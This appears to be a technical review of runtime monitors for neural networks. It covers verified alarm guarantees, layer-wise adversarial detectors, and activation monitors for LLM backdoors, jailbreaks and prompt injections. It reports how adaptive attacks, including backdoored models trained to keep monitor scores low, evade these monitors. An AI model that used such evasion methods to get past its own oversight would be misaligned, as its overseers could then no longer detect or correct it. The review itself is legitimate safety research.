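Someone relying on the monitor for safety needs a guarantee about the decision and the alarm together. For an original input *x* and every permitted change δ, it should hold that

*D*(*x* + δ) = *D*(*x*), or the monitor raises an alarm on *x* + δ.

In words, either the decision stays the same or the summary moves past the threshold. This joint property allows the network to be fragile, as long as the monitor raises an alarm whenever the decision changes. It requires more than sufficiency, because a sufficient summary may still move too little to raise an alarm. The formula for the shortest hidden change can guide the search for a counterexample, but a proof has to rule out all counterexamples.

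A year before the widened monitor, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) showed in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* how to guarantee that an unsafe output raises an alarm. They studied an Audi network that plans a car's next position and heading from camera images. They recorded the ranges of neurons near the output, then used a solver to search for values inside those ranges that would make the remaining layers produce an unsafe output. If no such values exist, an input can produce the unsafe output only by pushing a neuron outside its range, which raises an alarm. This holds however someone has altered the image. The solver analyses only the last few layers, so the method can work even when the whole network is far too large to verify.

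They proved in this way that the network would not suggest steering far left when the road bends right. They could not prove that it would not suggest going straight, and suspected the problem was in the network itself. Ranges alone were often too loose for a proof, so in some cases they also recorded the differences between neighbouring neurons. Widening the ranges to avoid false alarms would make such proofs harder, because the solver would have to rule out unsafe outputs over a larger set of values.

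The guarantee also depends on a separate classifier, which read the same layer to detect whether the road bends right. If the classifier misses a bend, the proof no longer applies, which gives an adversary another target. For some conditions, such as traffic in the adjacent lanes, the classifier did little better than chance. A simpler program could compare the classifier's output with the planned path on every image and raise an alarm if they conflict. The proof shows, before the car drives, that they will not conflict while the neurons stay in range.

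### What current tools can prove

*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) formulated a version of the joint property for on-off patterns and tested it with Marabou, a program that searches for a counterexample and returns a proof if none exists. Each digit's pattern consisted of the neurons that were on in at least 99% of its training images and those that were off in at least 99%. The networks had four or six layers of 256 neurons.

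They chose seven images for which a change of at most 0.05 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, could alter the network's answer. Marabou proved for all seven that any such change either leaves the answer the same or produces an image that no longer matches the original digit's pattern. For changes of up to 0.3, it proved this for six of the images. On the seventh, it found a counterexample for one wrong digit and ran out of time on five others. For the digit 1, the proof needed no limit on the change, so the network classifies every possible image that matches that digit's pattern as a 1.

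The drawback is a high rate of false alarms. By their counts, about 78% of ordinary test images match the pattern for their digit, so a monitor that required a match would raise an alarm on the other 22%. If the pattern includes only neurons that were always on or always off in the training images of the digit, about 97% of test images match, but in that case Marabou found counterexamples.

Geng and colleagues needed stricter patterns for a larger network, which had 2,568 neurons and classified small colour photographs. They lowered the required agreement to 90%, which brings more neurons into the pattern. They then used Marabou to check each image against only one wrong class. It proved the property for six of seven images when changes were at most 0.012, but for only three when changes could reach 0.12. For the digits, patterns that strict matched only 8% of ordinary test images.

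Even a successful proof of this kind doesn't guarantee that a monitor in use will catch an altered image, because the monitor has no access to the original. Suppose someone alters a 1 so that the network classifies it as an 8. The proof guarantees that the altered image no longer matches the pattern for 1. But the monitors described above check the pattern for the predicted class, which is now 8, and the altered image may match that pattern. Proving the joint property for such a monitor would also require ruling out altered 1s that match the pattern for 8.

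The proofs also need long summaries. In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) removed neurons from the patterns one at a time, as long as Marabou could still complete the proof. For the three digits they report in detail, between 480 and 506 of the network's 1,024 neurons remained. A summary of about 500 on-off values is far longer than the few numbers, or single score, that many monitors use. The shortened patterns matched 97% to 99% of test images, although the paper also accepts proofs that hold only within a set distance of given images. Each search required more than 700 runs of Marabou, each lasting up to five minutes.

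Geng and colleagues call such proofs "currently impossible" for VGG-19, an image classifier with 8,192 neurons in the layers they studied. They instead tested VGG-19's patterns with adversarial images, and the patterns rejected every one. However, the test was not adaptive, because they had made the images to fool the classifier and not the pattern check. They also compared each image with the pattern of its original class.

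Newer tools have made the process easier to automate. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes a program that learns rules of the form "if these neurons take these values, the output is a 2" and then tries to prove them with Marabou. One rule held for all 917 training images that matched it, but for only about 95% of matching test images. When a proof fails, the program shrinks the region the rule covers and tries again, if necessary down to a single training image. A user therefore has to check how much a proven rule covers.

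Faster tools than Marabou may extend these results. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven verification tools, with α,β-CROWN in first place. The competition's format describes a counterexample as a combination of conditions on a network's inputs and outputs, so an engineer could express the joint property by adding the monitored neurons to the outputs. The tool would then search for a permitted input that changes the decision while keeping every monitored neuron in range.

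The competition's 2025 benchmarks included VGG-16, a close relative of VGG-19, but a task may cover only one image and one bound on how much it can change. Proving something about every image that matches a pattern is much harder. Kaulen and colleagues still describe verifying neural networks as an open problem.

A proof's reliability also depends on the program that produces it. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) examined programs that certify that small changes to an input cannot alter its classification. They showed that earlier programs of this kind could give false assurances, which an adversary could exploit. They wrote a replacement and formally verified its code.

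*Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation* (2025) describes formal verification as computationally intractable for language models and instead estimates statistically how likely a small random change is to alter the output. Such estimates are feasible for large models, but like the random-noise tests described earlier, they can easily miss the changes an adversary would choose.

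## Detecting adversarial inputs by watching several layers at once

For networks too large for such proofs, engineers have to rely on statistical monitors. The best argument for these monitors is that an adversarial input must change the computation somewhere. A slightly altered image is nearly identical to the original but produces a different answer, so the difference between the two usually has to grow as they pass through the network. A monitor that reads many layers has a chance of detecting where this happens.

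This argument is weaker for deeper networks. Suppose the difference is 1,000 times as large at the output as it was in the image. The total growth is the product of the growth at each layer, so in a network of ten layers, at least one layer must roughly double the difference. If ordinary variation never doubles in one layer, the monitor can raise an alarm. But in a network of 100 layers, growth of about 7% per layer is enough, so an adversary who spread the growth evenly might keep every layer within its normal range.

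### What a distance gains and loses

A monitor of this kind needs a measure of how unusual an activation is. One candidate is the length of the *residual*, the part of an activation that a summary or reconstruction leaves out. *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders* (2020) describes such a test, in which small networks at several hidden layers compress and then reconstruct the activation. Unusual reconstruction errors suggest an adversarial image, and the deepest layers were the most informative.

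Another candidate is the Mahalanobis distance, which *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) applied to hidden layers. The monitor computes each class's average activation from ordinary images, then measures how far a new image's activation lies from the nearest average. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) still uses this monitor as a baseline.

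The two measures give very different results in the three-activation example, where moving *h*₃ by −0.26 reverses the decision. The residual there consists of *h*₂ and *h*₃. Because *h*₂ normally varies by 1, the push lengthens a typical residual only from 1 to 1.03, which is too little for any usable threshold to detect. The Mahalanobis distance divides each movement by its normal size. The push is 2.6 standard deviations of *h*₃, so on average it adds 2.6², or 6.8, to a squared distance that normally averages 3 and has a standard deviation of about 2.4. At a threshold that gives 5% false alarms, the distance detects the push on about 57% of ordinary inputs. It misses the push on the input worked through earlier, with *h*₁ = 5.

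Most of this advantage disappears if the decision depends on many directions. Suppose *h*₃ is replaced by 100 activations, each with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a weight of 2 in the decision. Together they influence ordinary decisions as much as *h*₃ did, and a push of length 0.26 still reverses the decision. The push moves each activation by only 0.026, about a quarter of a standard deviation. It again adds 6.8 to the squared distance, but with 100 activations that distance normally averages 100, with a standard deviation of 14. At a 5% false alarm rate, the monitor catches only about 12% of these pushes.

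The push is still a movement of 2.6 standard deviations along its own direction, and a monitor that watched only that direction would catch about 74% of the pushes. The distance obscures this movement because it adds up ordinary variation from every direction, relevant or not. It uses no examples of failure, so it can't pick out the directions that matter.

Experiments on image classifiers support the first half of this calculation. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) found that leaving out the nine directions with the most variance changed the AUROC by less than 0.02. Most of the evidence of an attack must therefore lie in directions with less variance. The AUROC was above 0.98 for two simple attacks, but between 0.74 and 0.95 for two designed to find the smallest change that fools the classifier.

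These were all *fixed attacks*, which take no account of the monitor. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) compared fixed attacks with adaptive ones, which also try to evade the monitor. It studied a case of excessive invariance, in which images were altered until people could no longer recognise them but the classifier kept its original answer. With a threshold set for 5% false alarms, a Mahalanobis monitor flagged every image from the fixed attack. The images from the adaptive attack evaded the monitor, and the classifier kept its answer as reliably as before. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a study of medical scans, also notes that the Mahalanobis distance detects typical attacks well but remains vulnerable to adaptive ones.

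### A few large shifts

Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, tested directly whether adversarial changes grow abnormally between layers. They ran each image through a network in its original form *x* and in an altered form *x*′, and measured how far each layer's activation moved:

*d*ₖ = ‖*z*ₖ(*x*′) − *z*ₖ(*x*)‖² / *D*ₖ

Here *z*ₖ is the activation of layer *k* and *D*ₖ is the number of values in it. Dividing by *D*ₖ makes layers of different sizes comparable. The growth from one layer to the next is *A*ₖ = *d*ₖ₊₁ / *d*ₖ, with a tiny constant added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

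The researchers cropped images, mirrored them and added random noise to measure the average growth that harmless changes cause. They counted growth as abnormal if it was more than three standard deviations above that average. Across three collections of images and four networks, 3.6% of the harmless changes caused abnormal growth at one or more layers, compared with 87.5% of the adversarial ones. On average, the largest single jump made up 70% of an attack's total growth, which supports the idea that the growth comes from a few large shifts. The share of adversarial changes that caused abnormal growth depended on the attack, at over 99.9% for PGD, 80% for AutoAttack and 76% for Carlini-Wagner.

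These measurements require the original image, which a monitor in use doesn't have. Yun and colleagues therefore designed two scores that need only the image being checked. They fitted both using ordinary images alone.

The first score is *recovery testing*. Small networks learn to reconstruct the activations of earlier layers from that of the last hidden layer. On ordinary images they do this about equally well for every layer, but an adversarial image often produces one or two large errors. If *e*ₖ is the squared error at layer *k* and there are *n* reconstructed layers, the score is

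(log *n* − *H*) × log(average *e*ₖ)

where *H* is the entropy of the errors after a standard formula has turned them into shares that add up to 1. The entropy is log *n* when the errors are equal and falls to zero when one layer has them all. The score is therefore highest when the errors are both large and concentrated in few layers.

The second score, *logit-layer testing*, covers the final step, from the last hidden layer to the output. The monitor slightly alters the image, using transformations it has learned that barely affect how ordinary images are classified. The score is high if the prediction changes a lot while the hidden layers change little. To combine the two scores, the monitor converts each to a position on a bell curve fitted to ordinary images, squares both and adds them.

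The combined score works very well against fixed attacks. Its AUROC was at least 0.96 for all five attacks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and ranged from 0.91 to 0.9999 across three attacks on the larger photographs of ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 AUROC for AutoAttack, 0.9999, conflicts with another result in the paper, in which the monitor missed 6% of AutoAttack images even when it was allowed to flag half of all ordinary ones. The two results cannot come from the same test, because missing that many images would limit the AUROC to 0.97.

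The adaptive test assumed an adversary who knows both the classifier and the monitor and can change each pixel by up to 3% of its range. An attack succeeds only if the classifier is wrong and the monitor raises no alarm, so the test measures the joint property that the proofs in the previous section were meant to establish. The table compares the adaptive attack with a fixed attack of the same size on the same classifier.

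| False alarms on ordinary images | Fixed attacks stopped | Adaptive attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.3% | 21–23% |
| 10% | 99.7% | 26–33% |
| 25% | 99.9% | 44–54% |
| 50% | over 99.9% | 69–75% |

Even an operator who rejected half of all ordinary images would miss at least a quarter of the adaptive attacks. In a different adaptive test, the monitor stopped 34% of attacks at a 5% false alarm rate, and 75% when the attacker's changes were about a third as large.

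Four older detectors stopped none of the larger attacks in that second test. One of them, *DLA* (2019), also reads many layers. *DLA* had reported its own adaptive test on CIFAR-10, in which 84.1% of the attacks succeeded, and described this as a significant improvement in security. The later result suggests that a stronger attack could remove the remaining protection.

Yun and colleagues also measured how often an adversary's two aims, causing an error and avoiding an alarm, conflict with each other. On images that a fixed attack had already altered successfully, a small step that pushed the classifier further into error also raised the recovery score in 99.8% of cases. On unaltered images, the two aims conflicted in only 54% of cases, hardly more than chance. Errors reached without regard to the monitor therefore tend to leave traces in the layers, but errors reached in other ways may not.

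The monitor did much better when paired with a classifier trained to resist small alterations. Together they stopped over 93% of adaptive attacks at a 5% false alarm rate. Some of this robustness came from the classifier. In another adaptive test, one such classifier withstood 56% of attacks alone and 83% with the monitor.

Harmless changes to images can also cause false alarms. A threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate flagged 79% of heavily pixelated images and 35% of noisy ones. Resetting the threshold on images of the same kind brought the rate back to about 5%, but an operator can only do that after learning what the new images look like.

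### Layer-to-layer changes in language models

Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, applied a similar idea to text. Their monitor reads the activations at the last token of a prompt, before the model has written anything. It takes the difference between each pair of adjacent layers, δₖ = *h*ₖ₊₁ − *h*ₖ, where *h*ₖ is the activation of layer *k*. This compares two layers on the same input, so the monitor doesn't need an original version of the prompt. The score for each difference is

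*s*ₖ = ‖(δₖ − μₖ) / σₖ‖

where μₖ and σₖ are the average and standard deviation of each number in δₖ over 200 clean prompts. This is a Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations between the numbers within a layer. A second Mahalanobis distance then combines the scores of all the layers, of which the four tested models have between 28 and 48, and this one does take correlations between layers into account. The monitor slowed the models by less than 0.1%.

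They tested it on three kinds of misbehaviour. A *backdoor* is bad behaviour that someone plants in a model during training and later sets off with a trigger, such as a particular word. A *jailbreak* is a prompt designed to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. A *prompt injection* is a planted command of the kind Gao tested.

| Model | Backdoor triggers missed | Jailbreaks using a role-play template caught | Jailbreaks with computer-generated endings caught | Plain harmful requests caught | False alarms in the jailbreak test |
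|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 9.4% | 92% | 66% | 27% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9% | 100% | 85% | 65% | 17% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.7% | 100% | 99% | 61% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 6.8% | 100% | 99% | 92% | 22% |

The backdoor figures average 14 combinations of trigger and behaviour for each model. Min and colleagues prefer averages of 4.2% for Llama-3 and 1.3% for the larger Qwen model, which leave out one combination per model where the monitor missed about 77% of triggers. They exclude these combinations because the models in those cases also misbehaved on clean prompts, so clean and triggered prompts looked alike. But the monitor is meant for operators who don't know whether their model has a backdoor, and they could not leave these cases out.

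The monitor flagged every injected text instruction, both in emails and in programming questions, on all four models. It was less reliable at detecting malicious code injected into programming questions, catching from 43% on Llama-3 to 100% on the larger Qwen model. The false alarm rate in these tests was between 13% and 19%, above the 10% target, and a service that blocked this many harmless requests would be hard to use. The monitor also needs clean examples from the setting where it will be used, because calibrating it on general instructions did not carry over to emails or code.

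On Llama-3, the monitor flagged 27% of plain harmful requests, only about twice its false alarm rate, with an AUROC of 0.65. A detector trained on labelled examples reached 0.99 on the same model, though it took several seconds or more per prompt, so the model's internals contained information that the distance did not capture. The 100-direction calculation suggests one reason. Each layer's score sums over thousands of numbers. If 4,096 of them varied independently, their squared distance would normally vary by about 90, and a push that added 6.8 would be lost in that variation. The monitor seems to react more to unusual wording than to harm. The detection figures also include flagged prompts that the model would have refused.

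All these results come from fixed attacks. The only adaptive test covered backdoors, with an adversary who trained the model to misbehave while keeping the monitor's score low. Min and colleagues tried three backdoors on Llama-3. Against the strongest version of this adversary, the monitor missed 4%, 16.5% and 76.5% of the triggers, while a version that read a single layer missed between 90% and 100%. Reading every layer made evasion considerably harder, though not for all three backdoors. Min and colleagues leave adaptive jailbreaks and prompt injections to future work, so the test does not cover an adversary who can change only the input, as is usual for an outsider.

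### Probes on several layers

Designers can use labelled examples to choose which directions a monitor watches. Liu, He and colleagues used them to build a monitor called Sentinel in *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (USENIX Security 2026). They trained a probe on each layer's activation at the last token of the prompt, then kept five to eight layers whose probes separated harmful from harmless prompts well but responded differently when someone reworded a prompt. A final classifier uses the activations of these layers together. The training data consisted of 1,000 harmful prompts based on sexually explicit images and 1,000 harmless descriptions of scenes at home.

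Sentinel's accuracy on fixed collections of prompts averaged between 91% and 94%, depending on the model. On a separate collection of jailbreaks, it was 91%, compared with 67% to 72% for three other monitors that use a model's internals. On a mixed collection that included tweets, accuracy was about 84%, but the AUROC was only between 0.60 and 0.78. The two can differ this much when most prompts belong to one class, because a monitor can then be right most of the time without ranking the prompts well.

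In the adaptive test, the adversary knew which layers Sentinel used and how it scored them. A version with one layer failed every time. The full version was harder to defeat, but up to 58% of the attacks still succeeded, so it caught as few as 42% of them. This is difficult to reconcile with the claim in the paper's introduction that accuracy stays above 94% under adaptive attack.

Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement over a single layer to conflicts between layers, since a change that lowers the score at one depth often raises it at another. They also ran a stricter test in which the attack had to keep the activations close to those of a refused request. The attack failed consistently, and they conclude that such attacks are effectively infeasible. But the extra requirement makes the attack harder, and a real adversary has no reason to accept it, so the 58% result is more informative.

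Other monitors follow how activations develop rather than combining them all at once. *TrajGuard* (2026) tracks them while the model writes its answer. It stopped an average of 95% of attacks across 12 kinds of jailbreak, with a false alarm rate below 1.5%, much lower than Min and colleagues reported. These were fixed attacks, and *TrajGuard* notes that adversaries who know the monitor remain an open challenge.

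In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) first tested older monitors against adaptive attacks. One of these monitors, HiddenDetect, compares activations with a fixed direction associated with refusal. On Llama-2, 78% of the attacks got the model to comply without triggering the alarm, as did 90% on Vicuna, another open model. These count as missed changes because the test checked the model's decision as well as the alarm.

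One monitor compares each new prompt with stored examples. At every layer, it records how highly the harmless examples rank among the new prompt's nearest neighbours. Harmless prompts tend to stay near other harmless ones throughout, while jailbreaks start near harmful requests and move towards harmless ones in later layers. The monitor uses rankings instead of distances, which makes it less dependent on the scale of the activations. It needs no jailbreaks for training.

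On Llama-2, this monitor caught 95% of fixed attacks with a 5% false alarm rate. It flagged only 2% of harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about baking a bomb-shaped cake. Against an adaptive attack on Vicuna, it caught 85%, twice the share that Sentinel caught in its own adaptive test, although the models and attacks differed. The monitor's designers also designed this attack, as with *DLA*, so 85% is best read as an upper estimate of its detection rate against a stronger attack.

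## Whether hidden layers add anything to the output: an audit of two driving models

The researchers in the previous section compared their monitors mostly with other monitors that read hidden layers. This doesn't show whether a developer needs the hidden layers, because a monitor that reads only the model's inputs and outputs might catch the same failures. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) tested this on two self-driving networks. The hidden layers predicted many failures well, but the outputs usually predicted them better, and adding the hidden layers to the outputs did not measurably improve the predictions.

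### Measuring what a summary adds

Suppose a monitor reading the outputs catches 60 failures out of 100, and a probe on a hidden layer also catches 60. If both catch the same 60, the probe adds nothing. If the probe's 60 include the 40 that the output monitor misses, together they catch all 100. The separate scores are the same in both cases, so they don't show how much the probe adds. Even a probe that scores lower than the output monitor may be worth adding, because it may catch failures the monitor misses.

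Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, proposed a direct test. They train one classifier on the baseline information *B* alone and another on *B* together with the activation *x*, and take the difference in performance:

Perf(*B*, *x*) − Perf(*B*)

Comparing probes separately suggested that information about parts of speech fades in the later layers of RoBERTa, a language model. The new test showed that only the information already available from the word itself fades, while the information RoBERTa derives from context remains.

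The result depends on which classifiers one tries, so a better classifier might still find a gain where those tested found none. By Gao's equation, activations add nothing for a reader with unlimited computing power. Hewitt and colleagues compare this to an encrypted document, which contains the same information about its topic as the readable version but is useless without the key. They therefore measure *usable* information, meaning what a chosen type of classifier can extract.

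### Two networks and their failures

LaneSegNet maps the lanes around a car using images from seven cameras that together cover every direction, according to *Optimizing LaneSegNet for Real-Time Lane Topology Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). VAD plans the car's path. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that VAD first turns camera images into a compact description of lanes, road users and their paths, then plans from that description. There was already reason to expect VAD's hidden layers to be useful, because RiskMonitor, presented in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), uses them to predict whether a planned path risks a collision.

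Advani and colleagues had to define failure for each frame, or moment of driving. For LaneSegNet, they matched the lanes it drew with the real ones and measured the *Chamfer distance* between them, which is the distance from each point on one line to the nearest point on the other, averaged in both directions. A frame counts as a failure if the average over its matched lanes exceeds 0.5 m. Lanes that LaneSegNet missed or invented have no match and don't count, although either could be dangerous.

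The main measure for VAD is the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path, taken at six points over the next three seconds. An average above 2 m counts as a failure.

### How the audit worked

The audit tested whether the networks make more errors when their activations are unusual, whether a trained probe can predict those errors, and whether the activations improve a monitor that already has the outputs.

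To measure how unusual an activation is, Advani and colleagues reduced it to 128 principal components, *z*, and fitted a mixture of 32 or 64 bell-shaped clusters to the training frames. The mixture gives each point a density *p*(*z*). The score is −log *p*(*z*), which is high where the training data were sparse.

The probes were small neural networks trained on labelled failures. The output monitors were the same kind of network with different inputs. For LaneSegNet, the inputs were 167 numbers calculated from the lanes it drew, such as their confidence, length, curvature and evenness of width. For VAD, they were 24 numbers: nine for the vehicle's own state, three for the driving command and twelve for the planned path.

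Frames recorded moments apart look nearly the same, so a probe could score well by recognising a scene from its training data. The researchers therefore kept all frames from one scene or recording together whenever they split the data. They also fixed every threshold before using the test frames.

The paper calculates uncertainty by *bootstrapping*. For LaneSegNet, it resamples the test recordings 2,000 times, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference between two monitors each time. The middle 95% of the results form an interval. If the interval includes zero, the data do not show which monitor is better, and the paper describes the difference as not "statistically resolved".

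### Lane maps

Frames with unusual activations tended to have worse maps. The best density score, which used the layer where LaneSegNet combines its camera images into a single view from above, had an AUROC of 0.729. The monitor flagged 16% of frames, and the average error in these was 0.66 m, compared with 0.47 m in the rest.

A probe on the same layer reached 0.773, so labelled failures helped it find relevant directions that the density score missed. Adding layers closer to the camera images raised this to 0.780, still below the 0.825 reached by the monitor that used only the finished map.

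Giving one monitor both the map and the hidden layers lowered the AUROC to 0.811. Hundreds of additional inputs can make a classifier worse by giving it more ways to fit chance patterns in the training data. Advani and colleagues therefore trained the two monitors separately and combined their scores. This raised the AUROC by 0.007, with an interval from −0.002 to 0.015.

A gain that small would hardly matter in practice. If an operator rejected the riskiest 40% of frames, 23.5% of the remaining maps would be failures with the output monitor and 22.9% with the combined scores. The intervals are consistent with a small benefit from the hidden layers, but a large one is unlikely with these methods.

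### Path planning

For VAD, unusual activations barely predicted failure, defined as either a path error over 2 m or a collision that the human driver had avoided. The density scores had AUROCs of 0.500 for the image layers and 0.526 for the view from above. A trained probe reached 0.844, but part of this improvement may come from the choice of layer, because the probe used 512 numbers from the layer where VAD plans its path and the density scores didn't use that layer.

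The table gives the AUROC of trained monitors for each definition of failure.

| Failure | Planning layer | Vehicle state, command and planned path | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean path error above 2 m, or a new collision | 0.844 | 0.900 | 0.890 |
| Mean path error above 2 m | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| Sideways error above 1 m | 0.875 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| Heading error above 10° | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
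| Less than 1 m from a vehicle or pedestrian | 0.705 | 0.703 | – |
| Contact with the road boundary | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |

None of the differences between the last two columns is statistically resolved.

A developer who tested the planning layer against a weaker baseline would have reached the opposite conclusion, that the hidden layer was necessary. For the failures in the first row, a monitor using the vehicle's state and command reached only 0.753, and one using the planned path and command reached 0.815. The planning layer scored higher than both and scored below only the monitor that had the state and the path together, probably because that monitor could check whether the path suited the car's current motion.

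### The circularity objection

Path error is calculated from the planned path and the path a human driver would take. The output monitor can see the planned path, so its success at predicting path error might be weak evidence that it can detect real hazards. The monitor can still be useful, since it has to predict the human driver's path and would have the planned path in a real car too. But the comparison could be unfair to the hidden layer.

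Advani and colleagues responded by adding the last two failures in the table. In 12.8% of frames, the planned path passed within 1 m of another vehicle or a pedestrian. In 15.3%, it touched the road boundary where the human driver's path did not. The output monitor has no information about other road users or road edges. VAD's hidden layers could contain this information, because VAD computes those layers from the camera images.

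The planning-layer monitor still predicted close passes only as well as the output monitor, and it predicted boundary contact less well. A more elaborate monitor, which read VAD's internal descriptions of 32 road users, scored 0.697 on close passes, slightly below the simpler monitors.

This answers only part of the objection. For close passes, the paper compares the monitors only separately, so the hidden-layer and output monitors might still catch different cases. Boundary contact is the only physical failure for which it reports results for a monitor that combines the two. None of these monitors was good at predicting close passes, the failure in the table most directly related to hitting someone, with an AUROC of about 0.70.

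Path error is a less reliable sign of danger. Three seconds into the plan, 79% of VAD's positions were more than 1 m ahead of or behind the human driver's, and 32% were more than 1 m to the side. Much of the error therefore came from differences in speed or timing, and driving slightly slower than a human is not necessarily a failure.

### Turning and driving straight

The heading results show how a high AUROC can mislead. VAD makes a heading error when its path points more than 10° away from the human driver's in the final second. The planning layer predicted these errors with an AUROC of 0.910, but the driving command alone reached 0.795.

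Suppose, for example, that a car drives straight in 800 of 1,000 frames, with heading errors in 16 of them, and turns in the other 200, with errors in 80. A monitor that gives every turning frame the same high score and every straight frame the same low score has an AUROC of 0.85, even though it cannot be used to predict which turning frames will have errors.

In the audit, every monitor performed close to chance on strongly curved paths, where heading errors were most common. The high overall scores came mostly from distinguishing turns from straight driving. The problem was milder for sideways errors, which occurred on 25% of nearly straight paths and 53% of strongly curved ones. On the strongly curved paths, the best monitor's AUROC fell to about 0.70.

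Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reading every probe score against two reference points. The *floor* is what simple inputs already predict, such as the driving command here. The *ceiling* is the best prediction possible from the full input. The share of the available range that a probe recovers is

(probe's score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Garg tested this on small networks that combine the results of several scientific studies. When the data changed, the share of variation that a probe explained fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the new data contained less to find. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09, so the probe recovered 78% of the range between them before the change and 82% after it. A monitor's AUROC may fall after a distribution shift for the same reason, even if the hidden layers are no less informative.

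### What the audit leaves open

Advani and colleagues studied two networks with fairly small probes. They also trained a probe on the output monitor's errors and again found no clear gain, but they do not claim to have tried every possible monitor.

The tests of VAD were also *open-loop*, meaning its plans never controlled the car. In each recording, the car follows the human driver's path whatever VAD plans, so one mistake cannot lead to another. RiskMonitor's designers also tested their monitor in a simulator where the plans control the car.

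The audit included no adversarial inputs. An attacker might alter an image to produce a wrong path that still suits the car's speed and command, and an output monitor could miss it. It is unknown whether the hidden layers would reveal such a path, and the missed changes described in earlier sections are a reason not to assume they would.

### Probes and text monitors on language models

*When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) made a similar comparison for language models. The researchers applied two fixed jailbreaks to Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, and tested how well monitors separated its harmful answers from its safe ones. Four probes read activations from one of the model's layers, and two text monitors read the prompt and answer. One text monitor was Qwen3Guard, a safety model with four billion parameters. The other was a seven-billion-parameter model that Guan and colleagues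 trained on the same examples as the probes.

The table shows two of the four probes and both text monitors. The *averaging* probe uses the mean activation over the whole text. The *rolling* probe averages scores over 16 tokens at a time and takes the highest average. The middle three columns come from a test in which the monitors checked each answer as it grew.

| Monitor | AUROC on complete answers | Harmful answers caught | Median point of first alarm | Safe answers flagged | Added calculations per conversation |
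|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging probe | 0.982 | 90.8% | 29% of the way through | 8.1% | 2.3 million |
| Rolling probe | 0.971 | 91.3% | 14% | 1.7% | 4.5 million |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.996 | 94.8% | 3% | 5.8% | 3.4 trillion |
| Trained text monitor | 0.995 | 57.5% | 16% | 16.3% | 7.0 trillion |

Qwen3Guard was the most accurate and the fastest to raise an alarm. The rolling probe came close, raised fewer false alarms and added about 750,000 times less computation. The trained text monitor was nearly perfect on complete answers but missed over 40% of harmful ones while they were still being generated, so accuracy on finished text does not guarantee early detection. Guan and colleagues did not record where the harmful content began, so even an early alarm may have come after the first harmful sentence.

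The probes' thresholds were less reliable than their rankings. Thresholds meant to flag 5% of safe, complete answers flagged 19% with the averaging probe and 12% with the rolling probe, but 5.6% with Qwen3Guard. Guan and colleagues set the thresholds on only 51 safe answers, fewer than the 59 that Gao calculated a developer needs for a 5% limit.

In these results, as in the driving audit, a good output monitor is at least as accurate as a probe. VAD's output monitor takes 24 numbers as input and needs about as little compute as a monitor can, so using the hidden layer instead saves no compute. A good text monitor, however, is itself a language model, so replacing it with a probe saves a great deal. A developer can also run a probe on everything and a language model only where needed, a kind of combination that Google has studied for Gemini.

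Probes save compute only if they read activations the monitored model has already produced. Guan and colleagues also fed answers from two smaller models through Qwen2.5-32B to obtain activations for the probes. This required a full run of the large model, and the probes became less accurate. On answers from a model that reasons before replying, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.887, compared with 0.955 for the trained text monitor.

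Guan and colleagues never added a probe to a text monitor, so they did not measure how much the probe would improve it. They also used only fixed jailbreak attacks, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

### What the original activations add

*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring what hidden layers add to the output. Four open models judged who was in the wrong in a personal dispute, and the user's message hinted at a preferred answer. The monitor had to predict whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. In a second task, the hint was a command planted in software the model was reviewing.

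One monitor read the activations from the original conversation. Others read activations from the same model as it reread the conversation paraphrased, in a different chat format, or with an extra instruction at the start. If the original activations contained something that the text did not reveal, the first monitor should have done much better. On the personal disputes, the first monitor had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, depending on the model, while the best of the others had 0.95 to 0.97. Across both tasks, its advantage was at most 0.014.

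One number from the output, the difference between the log-probabilities of the model's two possible answers, did almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96. But it was much less reliable on disputes where rewording changed how the model responded to the hint, and the original activations often had a larger advantage there. Adversarial inputs also rely on small changes that alter a decision, so the average may understate how much activations help against them. Oldfield and colleagues did not run an adaptive test that could settle this.

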